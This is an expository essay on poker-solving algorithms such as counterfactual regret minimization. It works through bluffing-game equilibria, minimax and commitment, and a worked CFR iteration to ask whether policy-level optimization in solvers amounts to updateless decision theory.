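# Policy-level reasoning in poker-solving algorithms and whether it amounts to updatelessness

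## Poker as a game tree, and what the question is

Poker solvers are programs that calculate how to play poker instead of imitating human players. The best known are Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, and Pluribus, its successor for six-player tables. Libratus was the first AI to defeat top humans at two-player ("heads-up") no-limit Texas hold'em (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*). Both programs are based on counterfactual regret minimization, a family of algorithms that Li and Huang (2026, *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*) still describe as the dominant one for large games with hidden information.

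A solver of this kind computes how often to fold, call or raise with every hand it might hold, then uses the frequencies for the hand it has. Some decision theorists think that rational agents in general should choose this way, settling on the best overall rule before they learn anything and then following it. They call this updateless choice. Their theory does not yet settle what would happen if the agent's own algorithm gave a different answer from the one it does give. Poker solvers are a natural test case because they beat professionals without any such theory.

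### The game tree

In two-player hold'em, one player posts a forced bet, the big blind, and the other posts half as much, the small blind. Each player then receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer turns up three shared cards, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting after each step. On her turn, a player may fold and give up the pot, call the other's bet (or check, if there is nothing to call), or raise. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand from her two cards and the five shared ones takes the pot. Limit hold'em fixes the size of each bet, while no-limit hold'em lets a player bet any amount up to all her chips.

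Game theorists draw such a game as a tree. Each position, or node, stands for one complete history of cards and bets so far, including the cards that only one player has seen. At some nodes chance deals cards with fixed probabilities, and at others a player chooses an action. Every path through the tree ends in a fold or a showdown, with a payoff for each player. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), which introduced counterfactual regret minimization, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues count just under 10^18 game states in the two-player limit game. Brown and Sandholm give 10^161 decision points for the no-limit game.

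Hidden cards add one more element to the game tree, the information set. This is the set of all nodes that a player cannot tell apart when she acts, so one choice must apply to all of them. The player who acts first after the deal may hold any of 1,326 pairs of private cards, and for each pair, her opponent may hold any of 1,225 others. Her opening decision therefore consists of 1,326 information sets with 1,225 nodes in each. If she holds a particular pair of nines, for example, she cannot choose to raise against ace-king and fold against aces, because she doesn't know which her opponent has.

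A policy, which the poker literature calls a "strategy", gives the probability of each action at every one of a player's information sets. "Raise seven times in ten with a pair of nines, first to act" is one line of a policy. The whole policy has such a line for every hand and every course of betting, including courses that can't occur if the player follows the policy. There are too many policies for a program to find the best one by listing and comparing them all. Even if the first player had only two actions at each of her 1,326 opening information sets, never acted again and never randomized, she would have 2^1326 policies, or about 10^399.

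Nearly everything in this subject also depends on perfect recall, the condition that a player never forgets what she has seen or done. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026), a paper on the value of information, defines it formally as the requirement that any two of a player's nodes in the same information set follow the same sequence of her own earlier information sets and actions. Poker meets the condition because a player who reaches the last round of betting knows her cards and every bet she made. Bridge fails it if one treats a partnership as a single player, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, according to Battigalli's *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997). North and South have identical interests but cannot see each other's cards, so the team "forgets" North's hand whenever South has to act.

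### Reach probabilities and equilibrium

The reach probability of a node is the probability of arriving there under given policies. It is the product of the probabilities of every chance event and player action on the path to the node. Grouping these terms by who contributed them gives one factor for each player and one for chance.

The rest of this section uses one small example. All five shared cards are on the table, and Ruth holds a middling pair. Suppose Sam can hold only a strong hand, which beats hers, or a weak hand, which loses to it, and that chance deals him each with probability one half. In an earlier round, Sam bet the same way with either hand, and Ruth's policy was to call that bet eight times in ten. The pot now holds 6 chips, and Sam bets 3 more. His policy is to make this bet with every strong hand and half of his weak ones. Ruth can fold and gain nothing further, or call,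 which loses 3 chips against a strong hand and wins 9 against a weak one.

| Sam's hand | Chance factor | Sam's factor | Ruth's factor | Reach probability | Ruth's gain from calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −3 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +9 |

The two rows are two nodes in one of Ruth's information sets. Her own factor is the same in both. Perfect recall guarantees this, because she has seen and done the same things on the way to either node. Brown and Sandholm include this equality in their definition of the setting. The agreement between the two ways of judging a choice, described below, depends on it.

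Two-player poker is a zero-sum game as long as the house takes no cut, since every chip Ruth wins comes from Sam. A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against a given policy of the opponent. If Sam never bluffed, Ruth's best response would fold her middling pair every time he bet. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing policy alone. If Ruth plays an equilibrium policy, Sam could know all of it and still win no more on average than his seat is worth. The order of betting gives one seat an edge, but over two hands with the seats swapped the game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average.

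Solvers only approximate an equilibrium. Exploitability measures the gap as how much more a policy loses to its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium policy would. Researchers state it in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/h. Zinkevich and colleagues offer as a reference point a player who always folds, who loses the big blind in one seat and half of it in the other, for an average of 750 mbb/h. (They count in thousandths of a small bet, which in limit hold'em is the same amount.) They also note that a player with an edge of 10 mbb/h over another would need more than a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. Results at the table are therefore a noisy guide to how good a policy is. Luck does not affect exploitability, but computing it for a full-sized game is generally infeasible, and low exploitability in a simplified version of the game does not guarantee low exploitability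 in the full game.

### Two ways to judge a choice

Ruth can judge her call after seeing her cards and Sam's bet. Given his policy, the bet comes from a strong hand two times in three, so calling is worth 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 9 = +1 chip, and she should call.

She could also judge the decision from before the deal, by comparing two complete policies that differ only in whether she calls or folds here. The calling policy is better by 0.4 × (−3) + 0.2 × 9 = +0.6 chips per hand, so again she should call. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a study of players who forget, labels the two points of view *de se* (from the current situation onwards) and *ex ante* (from before the game starts).

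The numbers differ, 1 against 0.6, but the verdict does not, and the ratio between them is exactly the probability that Ruth comes to face this decision at all: 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. This holds in general. Write *r* for the player's own factor in reaching an information set, *w(h)* for everybody else's factor, chance included, in reaching node *h* within it, and *v(h)* for the value of playing on from *h*. Before the deal, this information set contributes to the value of her policy the sum of *r* × *w(h)* × *v(h)* over its nodes. Since *r* is the same at every node, it comes out in front:

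*r* × [sum of *w(h)* × *v(h)*].

Once she is there, the value she expects is the average of *v(h)* weighted by her beliefs, and those beliefs are proportional to *w(h)*:

[sum of *w(h)* × *v(h)*] ÷ [sum of *w(h)*].

The two expressions differ only by the constant factor *r* × [sum of *w(h)*], which is the reach probability of the information set. Ruth cannot change this factor by anything she does now or later, so if it is above zero, whatever raises one expression raises the other. This also holds if she revises her later play along with the present choice. The comparison would fail if she could reach those later decisions without passing through the present one, but perfect recall rules this out because the history of every later decision includes the present one.

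Economists have long known this. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) cite the well-known result that, with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent, meaning that the player would not prefer a different strategy for the rest of the game at any information set she actually reaches. Battigalli also restricts the result to information sets that are reachable under the plan. The restriction is needed because a policy's value before the deal doesn't depend on the actions it prescribes in places it never reaches. If Ruth's policy folds a seven and a deuce before any shared card appears, it can prescribe anything for that hand in the last round without changing its value before the deal, though judging from that spot she would still find some actions better than others. Brown and Sandholm's formula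 for the value of an information set leaves out the player's own factor and uses only *w(h)*, so it remains defined at information sets that her own policy avoids, provided that chance and the opponent's play could lead there.

The two verdicts can conflict when a player forgets. In an example Battigalli adapts from Piccione and Rubinstein, a player may take 3 at once or go on. If she goes on, a fair chance move gives *l* or *r*, and after seeing the result she may leave with 2 or gamble. If she gambles, she forgets what she saw and must pick Left or Right. Left pays 5 after *l*, Right pays 6 after *r*, and a wrong pick pays nothing. The best plan is to go on, then leave after *l* but gamble and pick Right after *r*, which is worth 4 on average. Yet when she sees *l*, gambling and picking Left looks better than leaving, 5 against 2. The verdicts disagree because her own factor at the final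 pick is 0 on the *l* side and 1 on the *r* side, so it can't be taken outside the sum. Gambling after *l* and switching to Left would raise her payoff from 2 to 5 after *l* but cut it from 6 to 0 after *r*. Battigalli doubts that she has any real reason to deviate, since at the final pick she would remember only her plan and would conclude that she had seen *r*. Piccione and Rubinstein still count the plan as time inconsistent.

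In their best-known case, a driver cannot tell one motorway exit from the next, and no plan meets both standards. The best plan in advance is to exit with probability 1/3, but the only plan the driver would still choose when reconsidering on the road is to exit with probability 5/9. *Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that in such cases AI systems and teams should judge plans by their expected value before the game starts. Poker players do not have to choose between the standards, because they remember everything they have seen and done in the game.

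The agreement also requires everybody else's policy to stay fixed while the player compares her options, and this second condition matters more for poker. Sam's habits can be anything, as long as they stay fixed. If he bluffed with only a tenth of his weak hands, calling would lose about 1.9 chips judged from the spot and 0.84 judged from before the deal, so Ruth should fold on either view. But the derivation used the same *w(h)* for calling and for folding. If Sam's rate of bluffing depends on whether Ruth's policy is to call, then *w(h)* differs between the two policies and can't be treated as a constant.

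### Updateless choice and logical counterfactuals

Updateless choice means ranking whole policies by their expected value before any observation, then following the best one even where another action looks better given what has been seen. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, an updateless agent picks the best policy by its prior beliefs, whereas the standard theories pick the best action by the beliefs the agent has after observing. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a procedure that computes the expected utility of implementing each possible mapping from inputs to outputs, keeps the mapping with the highest, and then returns whatever output that mapping assigns to each input that arrives. McAllister adds that an algorithm which remembers the winning mapping never needs to calculate an expected utility again. Almost the same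 description fits a poker program that plays from a stored policy.

This usually makes no difference to what an agent does. Arbital's short reference entry *Updateless decision theories* says the two principles yield identical policies in normal problems, which fits the agreement derived above. They diverge when something in the world responds to the agent's policy itself, as with a blackmailer who approaches only those he predicts will pay. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, claims that wherever the prescriptions differ, the agent that selects policies does better, because it can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but not vice versa. That is correct if one measures success from before the observations. Someone who thinks an agent should maximize given what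 it has observed will reject that measure, and the argument offers no independent reason to accept it.

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a fixed computation, such as the agent's own algorithm, had a different output. An ordinary counterfactual, such as "if Ruth had folded, she would have kept her 3 chips", changes one event and leaves the rest of the world in place. The two differ when an exact copy of the agent faces the same choice in another room. An ordinary counterfactual can change the agent's action alone, but a logical counterfactual about their shared algorithm changes the copy's action too, because the same algorithm produces both. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the first statement of the updateless theory, centres on what would follow if the agent's program returned one output string rather than another. Dai assumes that a "mathematical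 intuition subroutine" can answer this question, but does not specify how it works.

A deterministic program has only one output on a given input, so supposing that it returns something else is a contradiction, from which anything follows. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns Low, in an environment where High would bring 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. A procedure that evaluates options by searching for proofs can prove that the program does not return Medium, hence that "if it returns Medium, the outcome is 3" is true, and may recommend Medium as the best option. They conclude that no fully satisfactory formalization of logical counterfactuals yet exists. The LessWrong entry, last edited in January 2025, still lists the closely related problem of logical uncertainty as lacking a proper formalization. That problem is how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts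 one has not worked out, and the entry calls a theory of it essential to a full account of updateless decision theory.

Soares and Fallenstein treat policy selection and logical counterfactuals in separate sections, as two insights that Dai's theory combines. They trace policy selection back to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994. They also describe a theory that has policy selection alone. It is a version of causal decision theory, which counts only the effects that an action causes, modified to choose among policies instead of actions. This version handles the ordinary blackmailer correctly. On their account, logical counterfactuals become necessary only when the blackmailer predicts the agent from an old copy of its source code. The modified theory fails in that case because nothing the agent does now can causally affect the copy.

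So a system could in principle select policies without using logical counterfactuals, and poker solvers are the obvious candidates. They optimize complete policies before the deal, on ordinary computers and without the kind of "mathematical intuition" Dai had to assume. It is less clear that this amounts to updateless choice. With the opponent's policy held fixed, a solver and a player who simply updates on her cards would make the same choice at every decision they actually reach, and "updateless" would then describe only how the program organizes its computation, not what it chooses. The question is whether poker solvers select policies in the sense that matters to decision theorists, and whether they do so without needing logical counterfactuals.

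## Why the right play with one hand depends on the other hands

As long as the opponent's policy stays fixed, judging a choice when it comes up gives the same answer as judging it before the deal. Poker solvers instead compute policies meant to hold up against an opponent who has worked out how the program plays and adjusts to it. This matters most when the program bluffs. Kuhn noted in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* that people generally considered bluffing a matter of psychology, beyond the reach of mathematics. John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, disagreed. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) recounts a conversation in which he described bluffing and second-guessing as what games are about in his theory. A game with a single bet is enough to show how the theory works.

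### A game with one bet

All the cards are out and the pot holds 1 chip. Player A has a winning hand or a losing hand, each with probability 1/2, and she knows which. Player B knows only the odds. A may check or bet 1 chip. If she checks, the better hand takes the pot. If she bets, B may fold and give up the pot, or call with 1 chip, and then the better hand takes everything. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, call this Basic Endgame and describe a hand of five-card stud that comes close to it. One player shows a five, six, seven and eight, the other shows a pair of kings, and the first wins only if her hidden card is a four or a nine.

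The table gives A's gain from this point on, treating the chip in the pot as nobody's.

| A's hand | A's action | If B folds | If B calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Bet | +1 | +2 |
| Losing | Bet (a bluff) | +1 | −1 |
| Losing | Check | 0 (B has no decision) | 0 (B has no decision) |

B's gain is always 1 minus A's, so the game is zero-sum apart from this constant. A should always bet the winning hand, because checking gains 1 and betting gains at least 1. The only choices left are A's probability *b* of bluffing with the losing hand and B's probability *c* of calling a bet.

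If B always calls, A gains 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × *b* × (−1) = 1 − *b*/2 on average. If B always folds, she gains 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × *b* × 1 = 1/2 + *b*/2. If B calls only some of the time, her average gain lies between these two amounts, so the average gain she can guarantee is the smaller one, min(1 − *b*/2, 1/2 + *b*/2).

| Bluffing rate *b* | B always folds | B always calls | Guaranteed to A |
|---|---|---|---|
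| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3/4 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If A never bluffs, B can fold to every bet, and A wins only the pot with her winning hands. If she always bluffs, B can call every time. The most she can guarantee herself is 0.75, by bluffing with half of her losing hands.

B can find his calling rate by looking at A's losing hand. A bluff is worth (1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × (−1) = 1 − 2*c* to her. If he calls less than half the time, bluffing is profitable, and she can always bluff and gain 1 − *c*/2 overall. If he calls more than half the time, she can stop bluffing and collect more with her winning hands, gaining 1/2 + *c*/2 overall. Her maximum gain is lowest at *c* = 1/2, where it is also 0.75. A can therefore guarantee herself 0.75 and B can hold her to that amount, so the pair of rates is a Nash equilibrium.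 Counterfactual regret minimization reaches the same rates by repeated self-play.

A's gain for any pair of rates is

0.75 − (*b* − 1/2) × (*c* − 1/2).

If either player's rate is 1/2, the product is zero and the other player's rate makes no difference to the result.

### What fixes the bluffing rate

When B calls half the time, bluffing and checking with the losing hand are both worth 0 to A. She gains 0.75 on average whether she bluffs always, never or one time in seven. Someone who knew her cards, the pot and B's calling rate could compute the exact value of each action at this information set, but could not derive her bluffing rate of 1/2 from that information.

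A's bluffing rate depends on how B would respond to other rates. If A bluffed with 0.4 of her losing hands, B's best response would be to fold to every bet, and if she bluffed with 0.6 of them, it would be to call every bet. Either way, her gain would fall to 0.7. Ferguson and Ferguson call the general rule the Indifference Principle. When an opponent's optimal play mixes several actions, a player chooses her policy to make him indifferent between them. A therefore calculates her bluffing rate from B's payoffs. Judged before the deal, calling costs B 1 chip against the half of all hands that are winners and gains him 2 against the *b*/2 that are bluffs, so calling is worth *b* − 1/2 more than folding. The difference is zero at *b* = 1/2, when A makes one bluff for every two bets with a winning hand.

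The benefit of bluffing also appears at a different information set from the one where A bluffs. If A never bluffs and B responds by folding, her losing hand earns 0 and her winning hand earns 1. At equilibrium, her losing hand still earns 0, but her winning hand earns 1.5 because B now calls half the time. The entire increase in her average payoff, from 0.5 to 0.75, therefore comes from the winning hand.

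Her bluffing rate therefore falls if the winning hand becomes rarer. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* works out the case where the bet equals the pot and A wins with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. She should then bluff with only 1/6 of her losing hands. Her losing cards and the pot are the same as before, and B still calls half the time, so a bluff is still worth 0. The only change is how often she would have held the winning hand instead. Ferguson and Ferguson find that B's calling rate doesn't depend on the chance of a winning hand until that chance reaches a threshold, which is 2/3 for a pot-sized bet. From that threshold up, A can bet every hand and B does best to fold.

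The right rates of calling and bluffing also depend on the size of the bet. *Game Theory for Humans*, Hawrilenko's slides for a 2015 MIT course on poker, gives the rates for a bet of *S* times the pot. B should call with probability 1/(1 + *S*), and A should make *S*/(1 + *S*) bluffs for each bet with a winning hand. For a half-pot bet, B calls two times in three and A makes one bluff for every three bets with a winning hand. For a bet of twice the pot, he calls one time in three and she makes two bluffs for every three bets with a winning hand. But A shouldn't choose the size according to her hand. If she bet large with winners and small with losers, B could tell from the size which she had. Ferguson and Ferguson cite an unpublished result by Cutler that she may as well always bet the maximum.

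Bets still to come have a similar effect. Ferguson and Ferguson also solve a version in which A can bet a second time if B calls the first bet. If both bets are pot-sized and A has a winning hand one time in three, their formula gives a first bluff with 5/8 of her losing hands, compared with 1/4 if there were only one round. When B calls that bluff, A bluffs again only 2/5 of the time, but the prospect of a second bluff makes B's first call more expensive, which lets A bluff more often in the first round.

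The caller's decision also depends on his other hands. Hawrilenko works through a real hand in which a player faces a bet of 1.5 times the pot and should therefore call with 40% of the hands that beat a bluff. He ranks every hand the player could have at this point and finds that a pair of aces falls outside the top 40%, as does king-ten, which makes three kings with the shared cards, so both should fold. He then supposes that the player would also have come this far with several weaker hands containing a jack. Aces now become a call, although the shared cards and the bet are the same.

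A doesn't need to randomize to get the right bluffing rate if her losing hands come in more than one kind. If half of them are red and half black, she can always bluff with the red ones and never with the black, and B faces the same proportion of bluffs. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* describes a solution of this type in von Neumann and Morgenstern's poker model. The first player bets with the highest and lowest hands, checks with those in between, and never randomizes. Norman shows that this solution disappears once the first player can choose among many bet sizes, and offers one in which the player does randomize with low hands. In either case, B responds to the overall proportion of bluffs.

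Brown and Sandholm (2017) say in their Libratus paper, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, that the value of an action depends on the probability that the player takes it. This is true only if the opponent responds to that probability. If B calls at a fixed rate *c*, a bluff is worth 1 − 2*c* however often A makes it. They also say that the best play in one situation may depend on play in situations that have not occurred, and conclude that a competitive program must consider its policy for the whole game. For the same reason, solving part of a poker game in isolation during play can go wrong.

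### Worst cases before and after the deal

Suppose A doesn't know how often B calls, and judges every option by its worst case. If she chooses after seeing a losing hand, she never bluffs, because checking always brings 0 while a bluff might lose 1. If she applies the same standard to whole policies before the deal, she should bluff with the losing hand half the time, which guarantees her 0.75 overall, compared with 0.5 for never bluffing. Her choice therefore depends on whether she judges before or after seeing her hand, even though she has forgotten nothing.

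*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) studies disagreements of this kind. Its agent has a set of probability distributions and picks the action with the best worst case over the set. The paper models the worst case as a hostile bookie who picks the distribution, and shows that the agent's best choice depends on when the bookie picks. If he picks before the agent's observation, the best rule in advance may differ from what looks best afterwards. If he picks after seeing what the agent has observed, the agent should update on the observation and then choose the action with the best worst case.

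In the bluffing game, a bookie who picks late is like an opponent who can see A's cards. He would fold to her winning hand and call her bluffs, so A could do no better than the 0.5 she gains by never bluffing. B can't see her cards, so he has to call equally often against both hands. If A considers only her losing hand and prepares for a certain call, she is guarding against an opponent who can see her cards rather than against B. The policy computed before the deal is therefore the right one for this game.

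Here, choosing a whole policy does give a different answer than choosing hand by hand, but the difference comes from the worst-case standard, not from updating on the cards. Grünwald and Halpern note that no such inconsistency arises for an agent with a single probability distribution. If A assigns any particular number to B's calling rate, the two methods agree. At a rate of 1/2, for example, A does equally well under both however often she bluffs.

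### The minimax theorem and announced policies

It was no accident that A's guarantee and B's limit both came out at 0.75. Suppose first that A must reveal her policy and B then picks his reply. The best she can secure is the highest of her worst cases, max over *b* of the min over *c*. If B must reveal his policy first, A gets the lowest of her best cases, min over *c* of the max over *b*. Replying to a known policy can't be worse than revealing one's own, so the first number can never exceed the second. The minimax theorem, which goes back to von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, establishes that in a finite two-player zero-sum game they are equal:

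max over A's policies of [min over B's policies of A's gain] = min over B's policies of [max over A's policies of A's gain].

This number is the value of the game. The theorem requires that players be allowed to randomize. If A had to always bluff or never bluff, the most she could guarantee would be 0.5. If B had to always call or never call, he could not hold her below 1. When both can randomize, A can guarantee 0.75 on average, and B can hold her to that.

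Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) explains what this means for commitment. A Stackelberg policy is the best policy for a player who must commit to it and reveal it before the other player acts. In a zero-sum game, the other player will choose the reply that is worst for her, so her best commitments are the policies with the highest guarantee. By the minimax theorem, these are exactly her equilibrium policies. A gains 0.75 if she announces a bluffing rate of 1/2, and also if she keeps it secret and both play the equilibrium. Announcing a rate of 0.6 would reduce her gain by 0.05, as would playing 0.6 against an opponent who had worked it out for himself. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) cites the result as classic and uses it to find the best randomized commitment for one of two competing robotaxi firms with a single linear program,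 a standard type of optimization problem.

A can safely announce how often she bluffs, but not the outcome of the randomization. Conitzer stresses that committing to a randomized policy differs from randomizing over which fixed policy to commit to, because in the second case the other player sees the result before he replies. If A tossed a coin between "always bluff" and "never bluff" and told B how it landed, she would gain 0.5 either way, compared with 0.75 if she told him only that she was going to toss it.

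The theorem gives less guidance on what the player who hears the announcement should do. Once A has announced a rate of 1/2, B gets the same from calling and folding, so folding every time is a best response. But if A could then change her rate, she would bluff with every weak hand and gain 1 instead of 0.75, which is the most that any policy of B's could let her gain. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the stakes whenever either player chooses scissors. The only equilibrium is to play rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with 0.2. Every reply does equally well against an opponent who has announced this policy, so the second player can "slack off" without losing anything, because the first can no longer punish it. Announcing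 a policy therefore leaves the value of the game unchanged, but it removes the other player's incentive to choose a policy that is hard to exploit. This causes problems in practice for programs that plan as if both players' policies were public.

The minimax theorem also implies that A's equilibrium policy never prescribes an action, at an information set she actually reaches, that does worse than another against B's equilibrium policy. If it did, switching to the better action would also raise her expected gain as calculated before the deal, because she has perfect recall. Her policy already earns the value of the game against B's, so she would then earn more than that value, which B's equilibrium policy makes impossible. Against B's equilibrium calling rate, bluffing with the losing hand therefore does no worse than not bluffing, even though it looks like a sacrifice made for the benefit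 of the winning hand.

The bluff can lose money against other opponents. If B called eight times in ten, each bluff would be worth −0.6. A policy of bluffing half the time would still gain 0.75 overall, but A could gain 0.9 by never bluffing. If she knew B's calling rate, she would stop bluffing whether she judged from before the deal or with the losing cards in her hand. The equilibrium policy keeps bluffing because it protects A against any opponent, not because it ignores what she has learned from her cards. The blackmail case is different because the better policy is to refuse even when paying looks better on the spot. A is never in that position at equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. She can be in games where the players' interests partly coincide, and commitment may help her there.

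## Counterfactual regret minimization

A few lines of algebra can find the bluffing game's equilibrium because it has only three decisions, but limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10^14 decisions. Early poker programs solved a simplified game as a single linear program, but the memory this takes grows with the square of the number of information sets, according to Bowling and colleagues. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) needs memory only in proportion to that number. The program plays against itself for many iterations, and in each one it adjusts the policy at every information set separately.

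### Regret over whole policies

Regret is how much more a player would have gained by using one fixed policy all along instead of the policies she actually used. After *T* iterations, A's average overall regret is

(1/*T*) × max over fixed policies *x* of [sum over *t* of (A's gain from *x* − A's gain from her own policy in iteration *t*)],

where B uses his policy of iteration *t* in both terms.

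In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret for both players means that their average policies are close to an equilibrium. Let *u* be A's average gain over all the iterations. Her regret is the most she could have gained against B's average policy, minus *u*. His regret is *u* minus the least he could have held her to, given her average policy. Adding the two makes *u* cancel:

A's regret + B's regret = (most A can gain against B's average policy) − (least A can gain with her own average policy).

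The value of the game lies between the two amounts on the right, so if both regrets are small, both amounts are close to that value. Zinkevich and colleagues state this result as a theorem. If each player's average regret is below ε, the average policies form a 2ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing only their own policy.

A program could use this directly by keeping a running regret for every deterministic policy, but there are far too many to track. Bowling and colleagues note that Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 information sets, has more than 10^86 deterministic policies.

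### Counterfactual value

CFR instead keeps a running regret for each action at each information set. To do this, it needs a measure of how good an action is at one information set, given everything else in the current policies. The counterfactual value of action *a* at information set *I* is

*v(I, a)* = sum over nodes *h* in *I* of *w(h)* × *v(h, a)*,

where *w(h)* is again everybody else's factor in reaching *h*, chance included, and *v(h, a)* is the player's expected payoff if she takes *a* at *h* and everyone follows the current policies from then on.

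The formula leaves out the player's own factor, which amounts to assuming that she made every earlier choice so as to reach *I*, while chance and the opponent kept to their probabilities. "Counterfactual" here refers only to this change in the player's own earlier choices. The calculation holds every other policy fixed, so it doesn't account for how the opponent would have played if the player's policy had been different.

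In Ruth's decision with a middling pair, leaving out her own factor of 0.8 gives the two nodes weights of 0.5 for the strong hand and 0.25 for the weak one, so calling is worth 0.5 × (−3) + 0.25 × 9 = 0.75. This differs from the earlier values of 1 and 0.6 only by positive factors, so the decision is the same. But if Ruth's current policy always folded to Sam's earlier bet, the value from before the deal would be 0 for both calling and folding, while the counterfactual value of calling would still be 0.75. The program can therefore keep improving its play in situations that its current policy avoids.

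The counterfactual regret of an action in one iteration is its value minus the value of what the player currently does there:

regret of *a* at *I* = *v(I, a)* − [sum over actions *b* of *σ(I, b)* × *v(I, b)*],

where *σ(I, b)* is the probability that the current policy gives to *b*. In the original paper, the value is first divided by the total weight of the information set and the regret then multiplied by it again, which comes to the same thing.

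### What happens in one iteration

Burch (2017), in *Time and Space*, divides each iteration into four steps:

1. At every information set, the program turns the accumulated regrets into probabilities.
2. It adds the resulting policy to a running average.
3. It computes the counterfactual value of every action under both players' new policies.
4. It adds the new regrets to the accumulated ones.

The first step uses regret matching, a rule that goes back to work by David Blackwell in 1956. If *R(I, a)* is the accumulated regret of action *a*, and *R⁺(I, a)* is the same number with negative values replaced by zero, the next policy is

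*σ(I, a)* = *R⁺(I, a)* ÷ [sum over actions *b* of *R⁺(I, b)*].

Regret matching gives each action a probability proportional to its positive regret. If no action has positive regret, all of them get the same probability. Burch notes that any other regret-minimizing rule could replace regret matching. Hedge, a popular alternative, has a better worst-case bound when there are many actions, but unlike regret matching, it has a parameter to tune.

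The average in the second step weights each iteration by *r_t(I)*, the player's own factor in reaching *I* under her policy of iteration *t*:

average *σ(I, a)* = [sum over *t* of *r_t(I)* × *σ_t(I, a)*] ÷ [sum over *t* of *r_t(I)*].

The weighting is needed because the theorem concerns averages of complete policies. Suppose a player's policy in one iteration always leads to *I* and raises there, while her policy in the next never leads to *I* but would fold there. If she tossed a coin before the deal to choose between the two policies, she would raise whenever she reached *I*. An unweighted average would have her raise there only half the time. The average therefore has to include the player's own factor, which is left out of the regrets.

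### Three iterations of the bluffing game

At the start of the bluffing game, every regret is zero, so A bets half the time with either hand and B calls half the time.

With the winning hand, A gains 1 from a bet if B folds and 2 if he calls, so a bet is worth 1.5. Checking is worth 1, and her current mixture is worth 1.25. She gets this hand half the time, so the regret for betting is 0.5 × (1.5 − 1.25) = 0.125 and the regret for checking is −0.125. With the losing hand, bluffing and checking are both worth 0, so both regrets are 0.

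B faces a bet from a winning hand with weight 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and from a losing hand with the same weight. Calling loses 1 against the winning hand and gains 2 against the losing hand, so its counterfactual value is 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = 0.25. Folding has a value of 0, and B's mixture of the two has a value of 0.125. His regret is therefore +0.125 for calling and −0.125 for folding.

The table shows the rates used in each iteration and the accumulated regrets after it.

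| Iteration | Bet with winner | Bluff rate | Call rate | Regret: bet winner | Regret: bluff | Regret: check loser | Regret: call | Regret: fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.125 | 0 | 0 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.125 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.125 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.125 | +0.375 |

In the second iteration, A bets every winning hand and B calls every bet, because these are the only actions with positive regret. With a losing hand, A still bluffs half the time, since neither betting nor checking has positive regret yet. But a bluff now costs her 1 chip, so she regrets not checking. B faces two winning hands for every bluff, so calling and folding are equally good and his regrets stay the same.

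In the third iteration, A stops bluffing. B still calls, but A now bets only with winning hands, so B's regret for not folding rises by 0.5, to 0.375. In the fourth iteration, B calls with probability 0.125 ÷ (0.125 + 0.375) = 1/4.

None of these policies is close to the equilibrium, in which A bluffs half the time and B calls half the time. Over the first three iterations, A's average bluffing rate is 1/3, her average rate of betting the winner is 5/6, and B's average calling rate is 5/6. A's average policy guarantees her 0.667, and she could gain 0.917 against B's average policy. The gap of 0.25 equals the sum of the two players' average regrets, which are (0.125 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.125 for A and 0.375 ÷ 3 = 0.125 for B. After ten iterations, the average bluffing rate is 0.47, the average calling rate is 0.28, and the gap has shrunk to 0.13.

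### How the other hands come in

When the program updates A's bluffing rate, it uses her payoffs with the losing hand, the chance of being dealt that hand, and B's current calling rate. It does not use the extra money her winning hand earns because she bluffs. Each update takes B's policy as given, so it is the same whether A's bluffing is judged before or after the deal.

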